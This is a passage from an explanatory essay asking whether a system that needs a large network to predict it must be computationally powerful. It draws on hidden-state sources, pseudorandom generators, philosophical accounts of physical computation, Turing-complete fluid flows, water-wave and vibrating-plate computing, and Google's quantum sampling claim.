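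One source had three hidden states and emitted the letters A, B and C. An observer's belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer for every possible input sequence, and used linear regression to look for a flat two-dimensional slice of them that matched the ideal beliefs. They found the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not simply forced the data into that shape.

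A second source repeatedly emitted two random digits and then a third that was 0 if the two matched and 1 if they differed. The source has five hidden states, but an ideal observer can pass through 36 belief states, partly because the observer has to work out where each group of three begins. Some of these belief states give the same probabilities for the next digit but different probabilities for later ones. The network still represented these states differently, but the distinction appeared only when its layers were combined. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

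Trained predictors do contain the extra structure that theory requires, and someone who studied only the network could easily mistake the fractal for a property of the three-state source. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network calculates with these representations. Their sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and they expected a model of natural language to need to compress its belief states.

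### Sequences that nobody can predict

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks like coin flips. Encryption software uses such streams to disguise messages. In one simple design, the program attaches each counting number in turn to the seed and puts the result through a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles any text into a string of set length. An ordinary phone can do this very quickly, but cryptographers believe that, for a good generator, no feasible amount of computing lets someone without the seed predict the next digit noticeably better than guessing. Trying every seed would work in principle, but a seed of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

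Unlike the argument about the two-state source, the existence of such generators is believed but not proven. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

If the belief is right, a source can be hard to predict even when its smallest predictor is small. The generator's own short program, with the right seed written into it, predicts any one of these streams perfectly, but nobody who lacks the seed can find that program. Someone who trained ever larger networks on the stream would see all of them fail, and might conclude that the source must be very complicated.

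### Predicting text and writing it

Language models such as GPT begin their training by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text written mostly by people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was replying to people who had concluded that these models can't become more capable than the writers they learn from.

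One of his examples is a list on the internet in which every line gives the hash of a phrase, followed by the phrase. Producing such a line is easy because the writer can pick a phrase, hash it, and put the result in front. A model that reads the line from left to right gets the hash first, so to work out the phrase it would have to reverse a function that cryptographers designed to be irreversible. Human error is a more ordinary example. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting which mistakes a particular person will make requires knowing a good deal about that person.

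Yudkowsky was writing about how capable a predictor might become, but his example also counts against inferring a system's abilities from those of the model that predicts it. If a model learned to reverse hashes in order to predict the list, that would be no reason to think the person who wrote the list could reverse them too.

He went further and wrote that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied with the example of a rock paper scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained program wins a third of its games, as it would by choosing at random, we learn nothing interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play. In the same way, Christiano thought,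 matching GPT-4 at predicting text was probably much easier than matching people at what people do. Jan Kulveit added that a system with limited resources would not use much of them on strings that take a lot of computation to work out.

In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. Christiano had never disputed that. His reply was that the difficulty of perfect prediction does not measure the ability of a predictor that is far from perfect, and this point applies to any claim about what one system needs to predict another.

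Tom Shlomi, also in the comments, pointed out that a text often states an outcome before the events that led to it. This explains why the list of hashes is so hard to predict. If every line gave the phrase first, a model could predict the hash by running the same function the writer used. The two lists have the same writer and function, and differ only in what the model has seen when it predicts the hash.

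### What the predictor cannot see

The observer of the two-state source also can't see which side of the card is facing up. If they could, they would need only two states and would predict better. The next digit is certain after A and an even chance after B, so the uncertainty would average 0.5 bits per digit instead of 0.678. Similarly, anyone who has a pseudorandom generator's seed can predict the stream by running the generator. These predictors are therefore large, or impossible to find, partly because they have to make up for missing information, which is not evidence of how much the source computes.

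A defender of the inference could accept all this and restrict premise 2 to predictors that receive the target's starting state and all its inputs. This version is considerably stronger because an exact copy of the target, given that information, can predict it. The smallest predictor therefore cannot be larger than the target. If we can prove that any such predictor needs at least a certain number of states, the target must have at least that many.

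However, this holds only if a copy of the target is among the models allowed. Consider a lamp with a push-button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp starts off, and in each of the next 1,000 seconds someone either presses the button once or doesn't. Whether the lamp is on at the end depends on what happened in every one of those seconds. A network that has no memory and takes in the whole record at once therefore needs at least 1,000 connections, and at least 10,000 for a record ten times as long. A network that can store a single yes or no from one second to the next can predict the lamp for a record of any length without getting larger. Both networks have all the information they need, but the first must be large because it has no memory, while the lamp keeps track of the presses by staying on or off.

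Missing information matters more in some neuron experiments than in others. Beniaguev and his colleagues trained their network on a simulated neuron whose every incoming spike they could record, so the network had far less hidden information to make up for than the observer of the two-state source. Someone predicting a living neuron in a brain usually has no record of most of its thousands of inputs.

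## What it means for a system to be able to compute something

Suppose a predictor receives all of the target's inputs, no smaller predictor would work, and the predictor's size reflects how much the target computes. Premises 1 and 2 then hold, and the argument depends on premise 3, that a system that computes as much as X can do what X can do. The phrase "can do what X can do" has at least three meanings.

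### One map, many maps or any program

Saying that a system can compute what a fitted model computes may mean that the system gives the same outputs as the model for the same inputs. This is true by construction, because fitting adjusts the model until its outputs match the system's, but it is true only to the accuracy of the fit and only for the kinds of input on which the fit was checked.

The claim that a system can do what the model can do may instead mean that the system can be adjusted to compute the other functions in the model class. But a network can match the system at one setting of its parameters even if the system has no parameters to adjust.

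Or it may mean that people could use the target for any task that the predictor's hardware can run. That hardware is usually a programmable computer, so this would include almost everything computers do. A computer has that range because engineers designed it that way, whether or not anyone ever uses it to predict the target.

DeepMind's cyclone network illustrates how these meanings differ. The network and the storm both map the state of the atmosphere on Monday to the storm's position on Wednesday, and the two maps agree to within the network's forecast error. Engineers could train a network of the same design on records of ocean currents, and it would then compute a different map. Nobody can retrain a hurricane, because it follows the same laws of motion whatever state it starts in. Unlike the hurricane, the chip that runs the network could also run a chess program.

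The inference uses "compute" in two senses. A good fit is evidence only that the system and the model map inputs to outputs in the same way. The conclusion is impressive because it uses the second sense, in which networks can recognise faces and computers can play chess. An example is the claim that a neuron can tell cats from dogs because a deep network predicts the neuron's output.

Unlike a hurricane, a neuron has something like settings, since the strengths of its synapses change with experience, so it has its own class of possible maps. Fitting a network to the neuron at one setting of its synapses does not show how large that class is, or whether it includes a map that sorts photographs.

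### A large circuit with one ability

Premise 3 can fail even for a system that certainly computes. Suppose a sealed chip has 20 input wires and one output wire, each carrying a 0 or a 1. The chip's maker flipped a coin for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, wrote the results in a table, and built a circuit that returns the listed result for any input. Nobody can reprogram the chip.

Engineers build such circuits from logic gates, which take two bits and return one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, each gate takes its inputs from the 20 input wires or from other gates, so there are at most 16 × 30,020², or about 14.4 billion, ways to choose and connect it. The number of possible circuits is therefore at most 14.4 billion raised to the power of 30,000, which has about 305,000 digits.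 But each of the 1,048,576 entries in the table can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible tables has about 316,000 digits. Circuits of this size can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the tables, and a table filled in by coin flips almost certainly needs a larger circuit.

The engineer Claude Shannon introduced this kind of counting argument in the 1940s. The count above overstates the number of small circuits, because it counts the same circuit once for each way of numbering its gates. Correcting for this gives a figure on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates for n inputs. For 20 inputs that is 2²⁰/20, or about 52,000.

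Any predictor built from such gates that is right on every input must be about this large, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 also holds, because the chip needs that many gates. But the chip can only return the bits in its table. It cannot compute which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger, although both would fit on its 20 wires and a circuit of fewer than 50 gates could compare them. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had only about 2,300 transistors, and with memory attached it could run any program that fit in it.

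A neural network that predicted the chip would have to store about a million random bits in its weights. With different weights, the same network could tell a 3 from an 8 drawn on a four-by-five grid. The chip cannot tell them apart, no matter how large a network is needed to predict it.

A proven lower bound on the predictor's size supports a narrower conclusion, that the system computes at least one map that smaller predictors cannot. The chip reproduces its own table, which no circuit of 30,000 gates can do. Similarly, a proof that no small network could predict a certain neuron would show that the neuron computes at least one map that small networks cannot, but not whether it could do anything else.

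A system can also compute a great deal and be trivial to predict. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes a machine that takes a number, calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, and then outputs zero either way. The rule "always zero" predicts its output perfectly, and the machine is useless for finding primes. How much a system computes, how many tasks it can do, and the size of its smallest predictor are therefore three different quantities.

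### Modelled by a computer, or acting as one

The chip computes something, even if only one thing, but many people would deny that a hurricane computes at all. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes systems that compute from those that don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), programs can simulate rocks, rivers and planetary systems, but it does not follow that these systems themselves compute.

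Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, distinguishes computational models, in which the modeller does calculations to describe a system, from computational explanations, which account for a system's behaviour by calculations the system itself carries out. For example, a pocket calculator shows 12 because it added 5 and 7. A meteorologist can explain a hurricane's turn north by the winds around it, without supposing that the storm calculated anything. Piccinini concluded that only the most trivial versions of the view that everything computes are true.

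His own theory treats computing as the work of a mechanism. *Review of Physical Computation* describes a mechanistic explanation as one that appeals to a system's components, their functions and the way they fit together. A hurricane has components, such as the eye and the rain bands around it, but they don't have functions in the way that part of a calculator has the function of adding. The parts of a neuron do have functions, so on this theory a neuron may well compute, though this doesn't settle what it computes.

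Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, start from the way people use computers. A forecaster uses a calculation to find out what a physical system will do. Someone with a computer does the reverse, and uses a physical system to find out how a calculation will come out. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, they first encode them, for instance by setting a high voltage for each 1 and a low voltage for each 0. The voltages in the circuit then change as the laws of physics require. Finally, the user decodes the new voltages as 11. For the device to compute C, it must satisfy

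D(H(E(x))) = C(x) for every input x in its range,

where E is the encoding, H is what the device physically does, and D is the decoding. Horsman and colleagues allow a small error where the task can tolerate one. They also require at least one basic operation and a well-tested theory of the device, so that its users have reason to trust an answer they do not already know.

This means that a device can compute only within a certain range. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, a later account of the framework from 2015, defines a computer as a device that works for a specific set of inputs and operations. So asking whether a system "can compute", like asking whether a model can predict it, is incomplete without saying what the system would compute and from which inputs.

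On this account, a physical process is a computation only if something encodes the inputs and decodes the outputs. Horsman and colleagues argue that this doesn't make computing a matter of opinion, because whether a student is entering numbers into a calculator and reading off the results is a plain fact. Whatever does the encoding and decoding need not be conscious or human. A computer could use a calculator, and the definition allows the rest of a brain to encode inputs for one of its neurons.

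They also insist that the user fix the encoding in advance. People sometimes let a stone or a soap bubble change over time, compare its first and last states, and then choose a calculation that would connect the two. This is nearly always possible because a physical state can be represented in so many ways. But if they have to see the final state before they can choose the calculation, they haven't learned the calculation's result from the object.

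### Does a rock run every program?

The simplest theory of computing requires only that a system's physical states correspond to the states of a computation. On that theory, almost anything computes almost everything. The Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures in turn. If we call the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input, so on this theory the rock has acted as a NOT gate.

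The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalised this in 1988. An ordinary object is always exposed to outside influences, so he assumed it is never in exactly the same total state twice. One can therefore divide seven minutes of a rock's existence into seven distinct states and label them with whatever states some abstract machine would go through. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object realises every finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. According to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

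If they were right, a hurricane could in principle do a supercomputer's work. But so could a rock, which is easy to predict, so the hurricane's ability would have nothing to do with how hard it is to predict.

Chalmers replies that a system computes something only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. A NOT gate at 0 always goes to 1. A rock at the first temperature warms to the second in the morning but may cool in the evening. The labels also cover only the states the rock passed through, while a program specifies what to do in many situations that never arise in a given run.

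He then shows that this requirement is easy to meet for machines that take no input. An object only needs a clock, which is a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The dial provides a separate starting point for each run that did not occur, and the clock provides the steps. Chalmers concludes that machines without input are too simple to be interesting. A machine with inputs must respond correctly to every input it could receive, which an ordinary rock does not do.

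Even these conditions do not determine what happens inside a system. A machine that always outputs zero meets the conditions for being the exhaustive prime tester if it is given a dial and a record of all its inputs. Each record is a distinct state, so one can label it with whatever state the prime tester would have reached. Chalmers therefore requires that the parts of a program's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that each part change in the right way for every combination of the others. A machine can still meet this requirement without running the program if every part stores the previous state of all the parts, but a machine with three parts then triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that his definition wrongly admits such impossible machines and may exclude some real computers, such as those that move data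 around in memory.

Bishop's (2002) rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system goes through the same series of states as a given machine running a given program. This may matter for theories of consciousness, if what a mind experiences depends only on what actually happens in it, but it matters much less for abilities. A written record of one chess game contains all the right moves for that game but no replies to a different opening.

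### A waterfall that plays chess

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more practical answer to Putnam and Searle. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he imagines someone claiming that a waterfall can play chess. This person lists some possible starting states of the water and the final state each leads to, then labels each starting state with a chess position and its final state with a good move in that position. With these labels, the waterfall turns positions into good moves.

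Aaronson asks how anyone would use a waterfall to play chess. Given a new position, the player would have to work out which state of the water represents it, put the water in that state, wait, and then work out which move the final state represents. Someone who already knew the good moves assigned these meanings to the water's states. Without such a person, the player would have to find the moves while translating. Aaronson conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs no waterfall and uses about the same time and memory. He does not prove this, and a proof would require detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave.

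Computer scientists have the same difficulty when they compare problems by translating one into another. If the translator may do as much computing as the problem requires, it can solve the problem itself and ignore the other one, so every problem appears to reduce to every other. To avoid this, they restrict the translator, for example to working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20. A translator with a small multiple of 20 bits of memory probably cannot solve the hardest problems that a fast computer can solve, though nobody has proved this.

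Together, these arguments suggest a test of whether a system can do a task. A user, whether a person or another system, must be able to set the system's inputs and read its outputs. The user must also have a method, fixed in advance, for translating the problem into an input and the output into an answer, and that method must not itself solve the problem.

A pocket calculator passes the test for division because pressing the keys for 50 ÷ 6 and reading the display is much easier than dividing. The sealed chip shows how a system can fail. Suppose someone wants it to compare two ten-digit binary numbers. They could find one input for which the chip returns 1 and another for which it returns 0, then enter the input that returns 1 whenever the first number is larger and the other input otherwise. The chip's output would always be correct, but only because the user had already compared the numbers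 to choose the input.

If every translation hid the work in this way, the test would show that nothing computes. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post on these arguments, raises this worry and argues that it is mistaken, because computer scientists know many translations that are much easier than the problems they connect. For example, pressing the calculator's keys takes the same small effort per digit whether or not the user knows how to divide.

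The test is harder to apply when a task has a fixed size. Chess on an ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table would list the best move in each, and a limit that grows with the length of the input means little. In such cases, one can compare the time, memory and equipment the task takes with and without the system. If the system saves none of these, it has not contributed to the answer.

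A hurricane fails the test for almost every computation. Satellites and aircraft can measure much of its state, but nobody can set it. Even if we could place every parcel of air where we liked, we would need an easy way to translate chess positions or bank accounts into arrangements of air, and nothing suggests that one exists. The only question we can clearly answer by watching a hurricane is where it will go, and we get that answer too late to use it as a forecast. People can use air to answer other questions when they control it, as aircraft designers do in wind tunnels, and engineers have built devices that compute with water or with quantum chips.

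A neuron comes much closer to passing, because signals enter through its synapses and leave along its axon. Researchers can therefore choose a task, train a neuron or a model of one on it, and check that their encoding does not already solve the task.

### From the target's abilities to the predictor's

The reverse inference is valid under some conditions. If X gives the same output as Y for every input, then X can do any task that Y does through those outputs. Suppose people use Y for a task T by encoding each problem x as an input E(x) and decoding the output with D, so that D(Y(E(x))) = T(x). Since X(E(x)) = Y(E(x)), they can replace Y with X, keep the same encoding and decoding, and get D(X(E(x))) = T(x). They don't need to know how either system works. If the task has a time limit, X must also be fast enough.

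The words "every input" are essential because a predictor with a good average score may fail on the inputs that a task depends on. For example, a smoke alarm is silent almost all year, so the prediction "silent" is right in nearly every minute, but a device that is always silent cannot warn anyone of a fire. An approximate predictor's errors must be small enough for the decoding to tolerate on all the inputs that the task uses.

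So if a predictor X cannot do some task with a given encoding and decoding, its target Y cannot do it that way either. A small model that predicts a neuron accurately on every input is therefore very informative, because the neuron can do nothing through its outputs that the small model cannot. A large model that does the same is less informative, because it rules out fewer abilities.

The reverse inference, that the model can do what the system can do, applies only to what the system does through outputs that the model reproduces. In 1980 Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and Daniel Dennett had made a similar point about simulated hurricanes. Horsman and colleagues explain this by noting that a computer simulates a model of a system, not the system itself. The computer is connected to the storm only through descriptions, so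 the simulation can produce a description of the rain but no water.

When a task's output is information, simulating the task also performs it. A simulated calculator, for example, produces real sums. Searle thought understanding was more like rain, which a computer simulation does not produce, while many of his critics thought it was more like sums. The reverse inference does not show which view is right. The distinction is clearer for a single neuron. A network that reproduces the neuron's spike times can replace it in a calculation, but to replace it in a living brain, the network would also need equipment that receives chemical signals from some cells and delivers them to others.

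## Hard-to-simulate physical systems used as computers

A hurricane is a counterexample to the inference only if it lacks the abilities of the computer that forecasts it. Stephen Wolfram, who argued that many systems allow no shortcut for prediction, also holds a view that puts the two on the same level. In *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a chapter of a 2002 book, he writes that every process, natural or artificial, can be viewed as a computation. He claims that there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication", and that almost all processes that are not obviously simple reach it. The weather is not obviously simple, so a storm would be as computationally sophisticated as a supercomputer.

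### Is everything complicated equally powerful?

Wolfram's best evidence for his principle of computational equivalence is that rule 110, despite its simplicity, is universal, meaning it can run any program. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that rules this simple typically behave like rules picked at random, so almost all rules that produce complicated behaviour are presumably universal too. This extrapolates from a small number of proofs. He also concedes that showing many systems are universal would not establish the full principle, because he means it to cover essentially any complex behaviour we see, not only what a system could do from some other starting state.

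Rule 110 can run a given program only from a suitable starting row, whereas a hurricane is a single run from a starting state that nobody chose to encode anything. Similarly, a computer with random bits in its memory is not playing chess, even though its processor could run a chess program.

Anyone using a universal system also has to protect the computation from errors. In rule 110, changing one cell of the starting row can ruin the program that the row encodes. Even if a hurricane were universal, it could end before finishing a program, because hurricanes rarely last more than a few weeks and universality doesn't limit how many steps the system may take for each step of the program.

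The principle is also hard to test. In *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, Foundalis points out that Wolfram expresses it only in words, though Foundalis accepts this because the same is true of a well-known thesis about what computers can do. Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. If it is a definition, calling a hurricane a sophisticated computation does not show that it can do any particular task. Wolfram allows a process to count as a computation even if it only generates the system's own behaviour, so a hurricane qualifies.

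If the principle is true, the inference's conclusion holds, but the size of the network needed to predict a neuron is irrelevant to how powerful the neuron is. Almost all complicated processes would be equally powerful, so a neuron that is harder to predict would be no more powerful than one that is easier to predict, or than a storm.

### A fluid that can run any program

A hurricane is a moving fluid, and Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* that an idealised fluid can be universal. They showed how to make such a fluid imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one place at a time, following a finite table of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, so a fluid that imitates one of them is universal too.

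Their first step, which they took from the physicist Cristopher Moore, is to turn everything about the machine at one moment into a point in a square. They write the tape and the machine's internal state as a row of 0s and 1s, with a mark at the place the machine is reading. If the digits to the right of the mark are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the height of the point is

y = 2s₀/3 + 2s₁/9 + 2s₂/27 + …

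The digits to the left of the mark give the horizontal position x in the same way. For example, if the digits on the right are 1, 0, 1 and then only 0s, y is 20/27. When the machine moves one place along the tape, the first 1 passes to the left of the mark and y becomes 2/9, which is 3 × 20/27 − 2. Moving along the tape stretches distances threefold in one direction and shrinks them threefold in the other. Rewriting a symbol moves the point to another part of the square. So one step of the machine amounts to dividing the square into a limited number of blocks, then stretching, squeezing and moving each one.

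Cardona and colleagues used a reversible machine, in which two different situations never lead to the same next one, so no two blocks land on the same place. This let them fill the gaps between the blocks to get a smooth rule that moves every point of a disk without changing any areas. They then treated the disk as a slice through a ring-shaped tube of fluid. A particle that leaves the slice at one point travels round the tube and returns at the point the rule assigns to it, so each lap carries out one step of the program. The particle eventually enters a certain region if and only if the program stops with a specified output. No general method can tell whether a program will stop, so none can predict whether the particle will enter that region.

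In their proof, Cardona and colleagues also require a starting point that one can construct from the program, its input and the output in question. Without this requirement, a much simpler rule that only shifts the digits along by one place could seem universal, because the starting point could contain a record of whether the program has stopped after each step. Shifting the digits would then reveal the answer, but someone would have had to run the program to write them down.

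### Why the proof tells us little about storms

The proof shows that one specially designed flow is universal, but real air differs from that flow. The encoding needs unlimited precision. If the square is a metre wide, changing the 21st digit moves the starting point by 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. At that scale air consists of separate molecules, so the equations for a continuous fluid no longer apply.

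The flow also has no viscosity, the internal friction that slows real fluids down. Cardona and colleagues calculated that if a fluid with viscosity ν starts at M times the speed of the original flow, its speed falls as Me^(−νt). A particle in it can therefore travel no farther than the original flow would carry it in a time of M/ν, so it completes a limited number of laps and the computation stops. Stirring harder or using a thinner fluid only raises this limit.

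The fluid in the 2020 proof also fills a curved space in which the mathematicians chose how to measure distance so that the flow would obey the equations. They have since removed this limitation in *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), which describes a universal flow in ordinary three-dimensional space. That flow is built from a flow in the plane, which keeps working after a small disturbance only if the disturbance fades quickly enough with distance.

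In both constructions the flow doesn't change over time, unlike a storm's winds, so only the particle's position carries information. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) describes universal flows that do change over time, but in a space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

### The bucket of water

People have used real water to compute, though with much more modest results. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex published *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket*. According to the *List of Physical Visualizations*, they hung a transparent tank of water over an overhead projector and used four LEGO motors to make waves in it. Light shone through the water onto cardboard, a camera filmed the pattern, and a computer filtered the images and passed the pixels to a perceptron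 (Heil 2021). Fernando and Sojakka trained only the perceptron, which works like a point neuron but outputs 1 instead of firing.

Their first task was XOR, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron that receives only these two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, cannot do this. It has to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It has to output 1 when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds θ too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

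The perceptron can solve the problem if it receives one extra reading, the product of the inputs, x₁x₂. It can then calculate x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The water can supply readings of this kind because the pattern of light from two overlapping sets of waves is not the sum of the patterns that each makes alone. It supplied about 700 readings where one would have been enough, and Fernando and Sojakka acknowledged that their method was excessive for the task.

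They then tried to tell the spoken word "zero" from "one". They had 20 recordings of each, all by the same speaker, and converted the sound frequencies into motor speeds. With the water, the perceptron classified about 99% of the recordings correctly. A perceptron trained on the raw input classified 75% correctly.

These are error rates on the training recordings, so they do not show how well the system would recognise new ones. A perceptron with 700 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 40 examples, even a random one. If the speech test used as many readings as the XOR test, part of the improvement may simply come from having more inputs.

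The experiment does show how a liquid can contribute to a computation. The water behaved the same way for every task, and the perceptron learned which ripples were useful. Engineers call this method reservoir computing. Maksymov (2023), in *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves*, explains that the reservoir, here the water, can be a network of random connections or a physical system, and that training the final layer only requires solving linear equations. He also notes that a physical reservoir may be unable to accept some kinds of input, and that liquids are much harder to control than electrical signals.

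### Training a metal plate to read digits

In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), Wright, Onodera and colleagues went further and trained the physical systems themselves. In one experiment, they shook a metal plate with a varying force and recorded its vibrations with a microphone. The force encoded an image of a handwritten digit, pixel by pixel, and adjustable settings that changed how the plate responded. They then converted the recording into a new force and applied it to the plate, making three passes in all, so that the plate acted as three layers of a neural network.

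Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the final error. This requires an exact formula for every step, and nobody has one for a real plate. Wright and colleagues therefore ran every example through the real device and measured the error. They used a digital model of the device only to estimate which way to adjust the settings.

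They also tried training on the digital model alone and then copying the settings to the real device, in this case one that sends laser pulses through a crystal. The task was to recognise spoken vowels. Although the digital model predicted the device very accurately, the device classified at most about 40% of the vowels correctly, compared with 93% when the device itself was used in training. Small errors in the model grew as the signal passed through successive layers and over many rounds of training.

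The plate classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly, about the same as the best linear classifier, which takes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten digits. When Wright and colleagues removed the plate and kept only the digital adjustments, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. A circuit containing a transistor reached 93%. The laser device reached 97% with the help of a trained digital layer that could reach roughly 90% alone. Wright and colleagues estimate that getting the same improvement digitally would typically take at least ten times as many operations.

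### Did the systems that were harder to simulate do better?

The results do not settle this, because the systems differed in more than how hard they were to simulate. The circuit was harder to model accurately than the plate and classified digits better, but its answer was the average of seven separately trained networks, while the plate had only one. Wright and colleagues attribute the circuit's advantage to its non-linear response, meaning that its output is not proportional to its input. Non-linearity often makes a system harder to simulate, and a network also needs it to do more than a linear classifier can, so it could explain both why the circuit was harder to model and why it scored better. Noise can also make a system harder to predict, without helping it classify digits.

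Wright and colleagues also estimated that realistic devices of this kind often run more than a million times faster than digital simulations of them and use less than a billionth of the energy. The researchers warn that these figures overestimate the practical advantage, and treat them as upper bounds. Someone who accepted the inference might conclude that the devices would outperform computers by that much at useful tasks.

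For example, someone could replace the plate in the digit-reading task without simulating it. A detailed simulation would have to follow the plate's vibrations from moment to moment. But the images have 784 pixels, so a linear classifier can read a digit about as accurately as the plate with 7,840 multiplications.

### A quantum chip against a supercomputer

In October 2019 Google said that one of its quantum chips had done in about 200 seconds a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The chip had 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Describing their joint state in full can take 2⁵³ numbers, or about nine quadrillion, and each extra qubit doubles this.

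The task is called random-circuit sampling. Aaronson explains that the chip applied a random but known sequence of quantum operations. Google then measured the qubits, which gave a string of 53 zeros and ones, and repeated the run many times. Each string is unpredictable, but the operations make some strings more likely than others. To do the same task, a classical computer has to produce strings with the same probabilities.

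Aaronson and Gunn (2020), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, study the statistical test that Google used. If p(x) is the probability that a perfect chip would produce the string x, the score for n qubits is

2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the strings produced) − 1.

Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect chip scores about 1. Google's chip scored about 0.002, so its output was mostly noise, but over millions of runs the difference from guessing was clear.

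In the week of the announcement, Barak (2019) suggested in *Boaz's inferior classical inferiority FAQ* that the estimate of 10,000 years might be too pessimistic about classical computers. IBM calculated that a supercomputer could do the job in two and a half days by making better use of its disks, which reduced the estimate by a factor of more than a million. By 2022, researchers in China had produced comparable samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. The original figure was an upper bound on the time a classical computer would need.

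### The teapot objection

The mathematician Richard Borcherds objected that the same reasoning would make a teapot a supercomputer. A teapot dropped on the floor "solves" the problem of how many pieces it will break into, and does so faster than any computer could simulate the fall. Aaronson (2021) replies in *Doubts about teapot supremacy* that this depends on what the problem is.

Google's chip had to produce samples with the right probabilities. The matching problem for the teapot is to produce numbers of pieces with the right probabilities, given its design and the height of the drop. A computer can do this easily. A teapot will almost never break into more than, say, 1,000 pieces, so the computer needs only a list of 1,000 probabilities, which someone can estimate by smashing many teapots beforehand. A commenter objected that the teapots would then be doing the real computation. Aaronson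 answered that finding the list is preparation, and that a program containing the list can produce as many samples as anyone wants. The same method would fail for the chip because its list would have nine quadrillion entries and every new sequence of operations would require a new list.

Aaronson counts something as an input only if the user can set it freely, or at least measure and record it completely, so that someone with an ordinary computer knows which problem to solve. Influences that nobody can control or record are noise. Borcherds could insist on predicting how many pieces this particular teapot will break into, given every tiny flaw in it and every gust of air, but Aaronson replies that the flaws and gusts are not inputs. By this standard, the detailed state of the air around a hurricane is mostly noise too.

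Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, suggested adding a machine that could make a teapot of any shape, so that users could choose the input. Aaronson agreed that this would be more interesting, since it resembles what engineers do with wind tunnels. He still expected any advantage over digital computers to be limited to a fixed factor, though perhaps one as large as the number of molecules involved, whereas a quantum computer's advantage could keep growing as the computer gets larger.

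### When difficulty becomes ability

Aaronson and Chen make a similar point about molecules. A molecule may be hard to simulate because it is performing a hard quantum computation, or only because nobody has noticed special structure that would make the simulation easy. They would be more convinced by a device that could make any molecule from an unlimited class, if there was also evidence that simulating molecules of that class is hard in general. They add that it would then be more natural to call the device the quantum computer.

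Being hard to simulate can therefore help a system perform a task, but only if users can control its inputs and read repeatable outputs. The outputs need not be identical each time. In Google's experiment, only their probabilities were the same from run to run. Fernando and Sojakka had to add motors, a camera and a trained perceptron before they could use water to recognise a word. The encoding must still not solve the problem itself.

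Even then, the system can perform only the tasks for which someone has found a working encoding. Google's chip met these conditions for sampling from its own circuits, and for a time no supercomputer had matched it. But the chip could not run a weather model, which a supercomputer can do. Borcherds rightly complained that people were confusing the result with building a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break codes.

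## How large a network it takes to predict a cortical neuron

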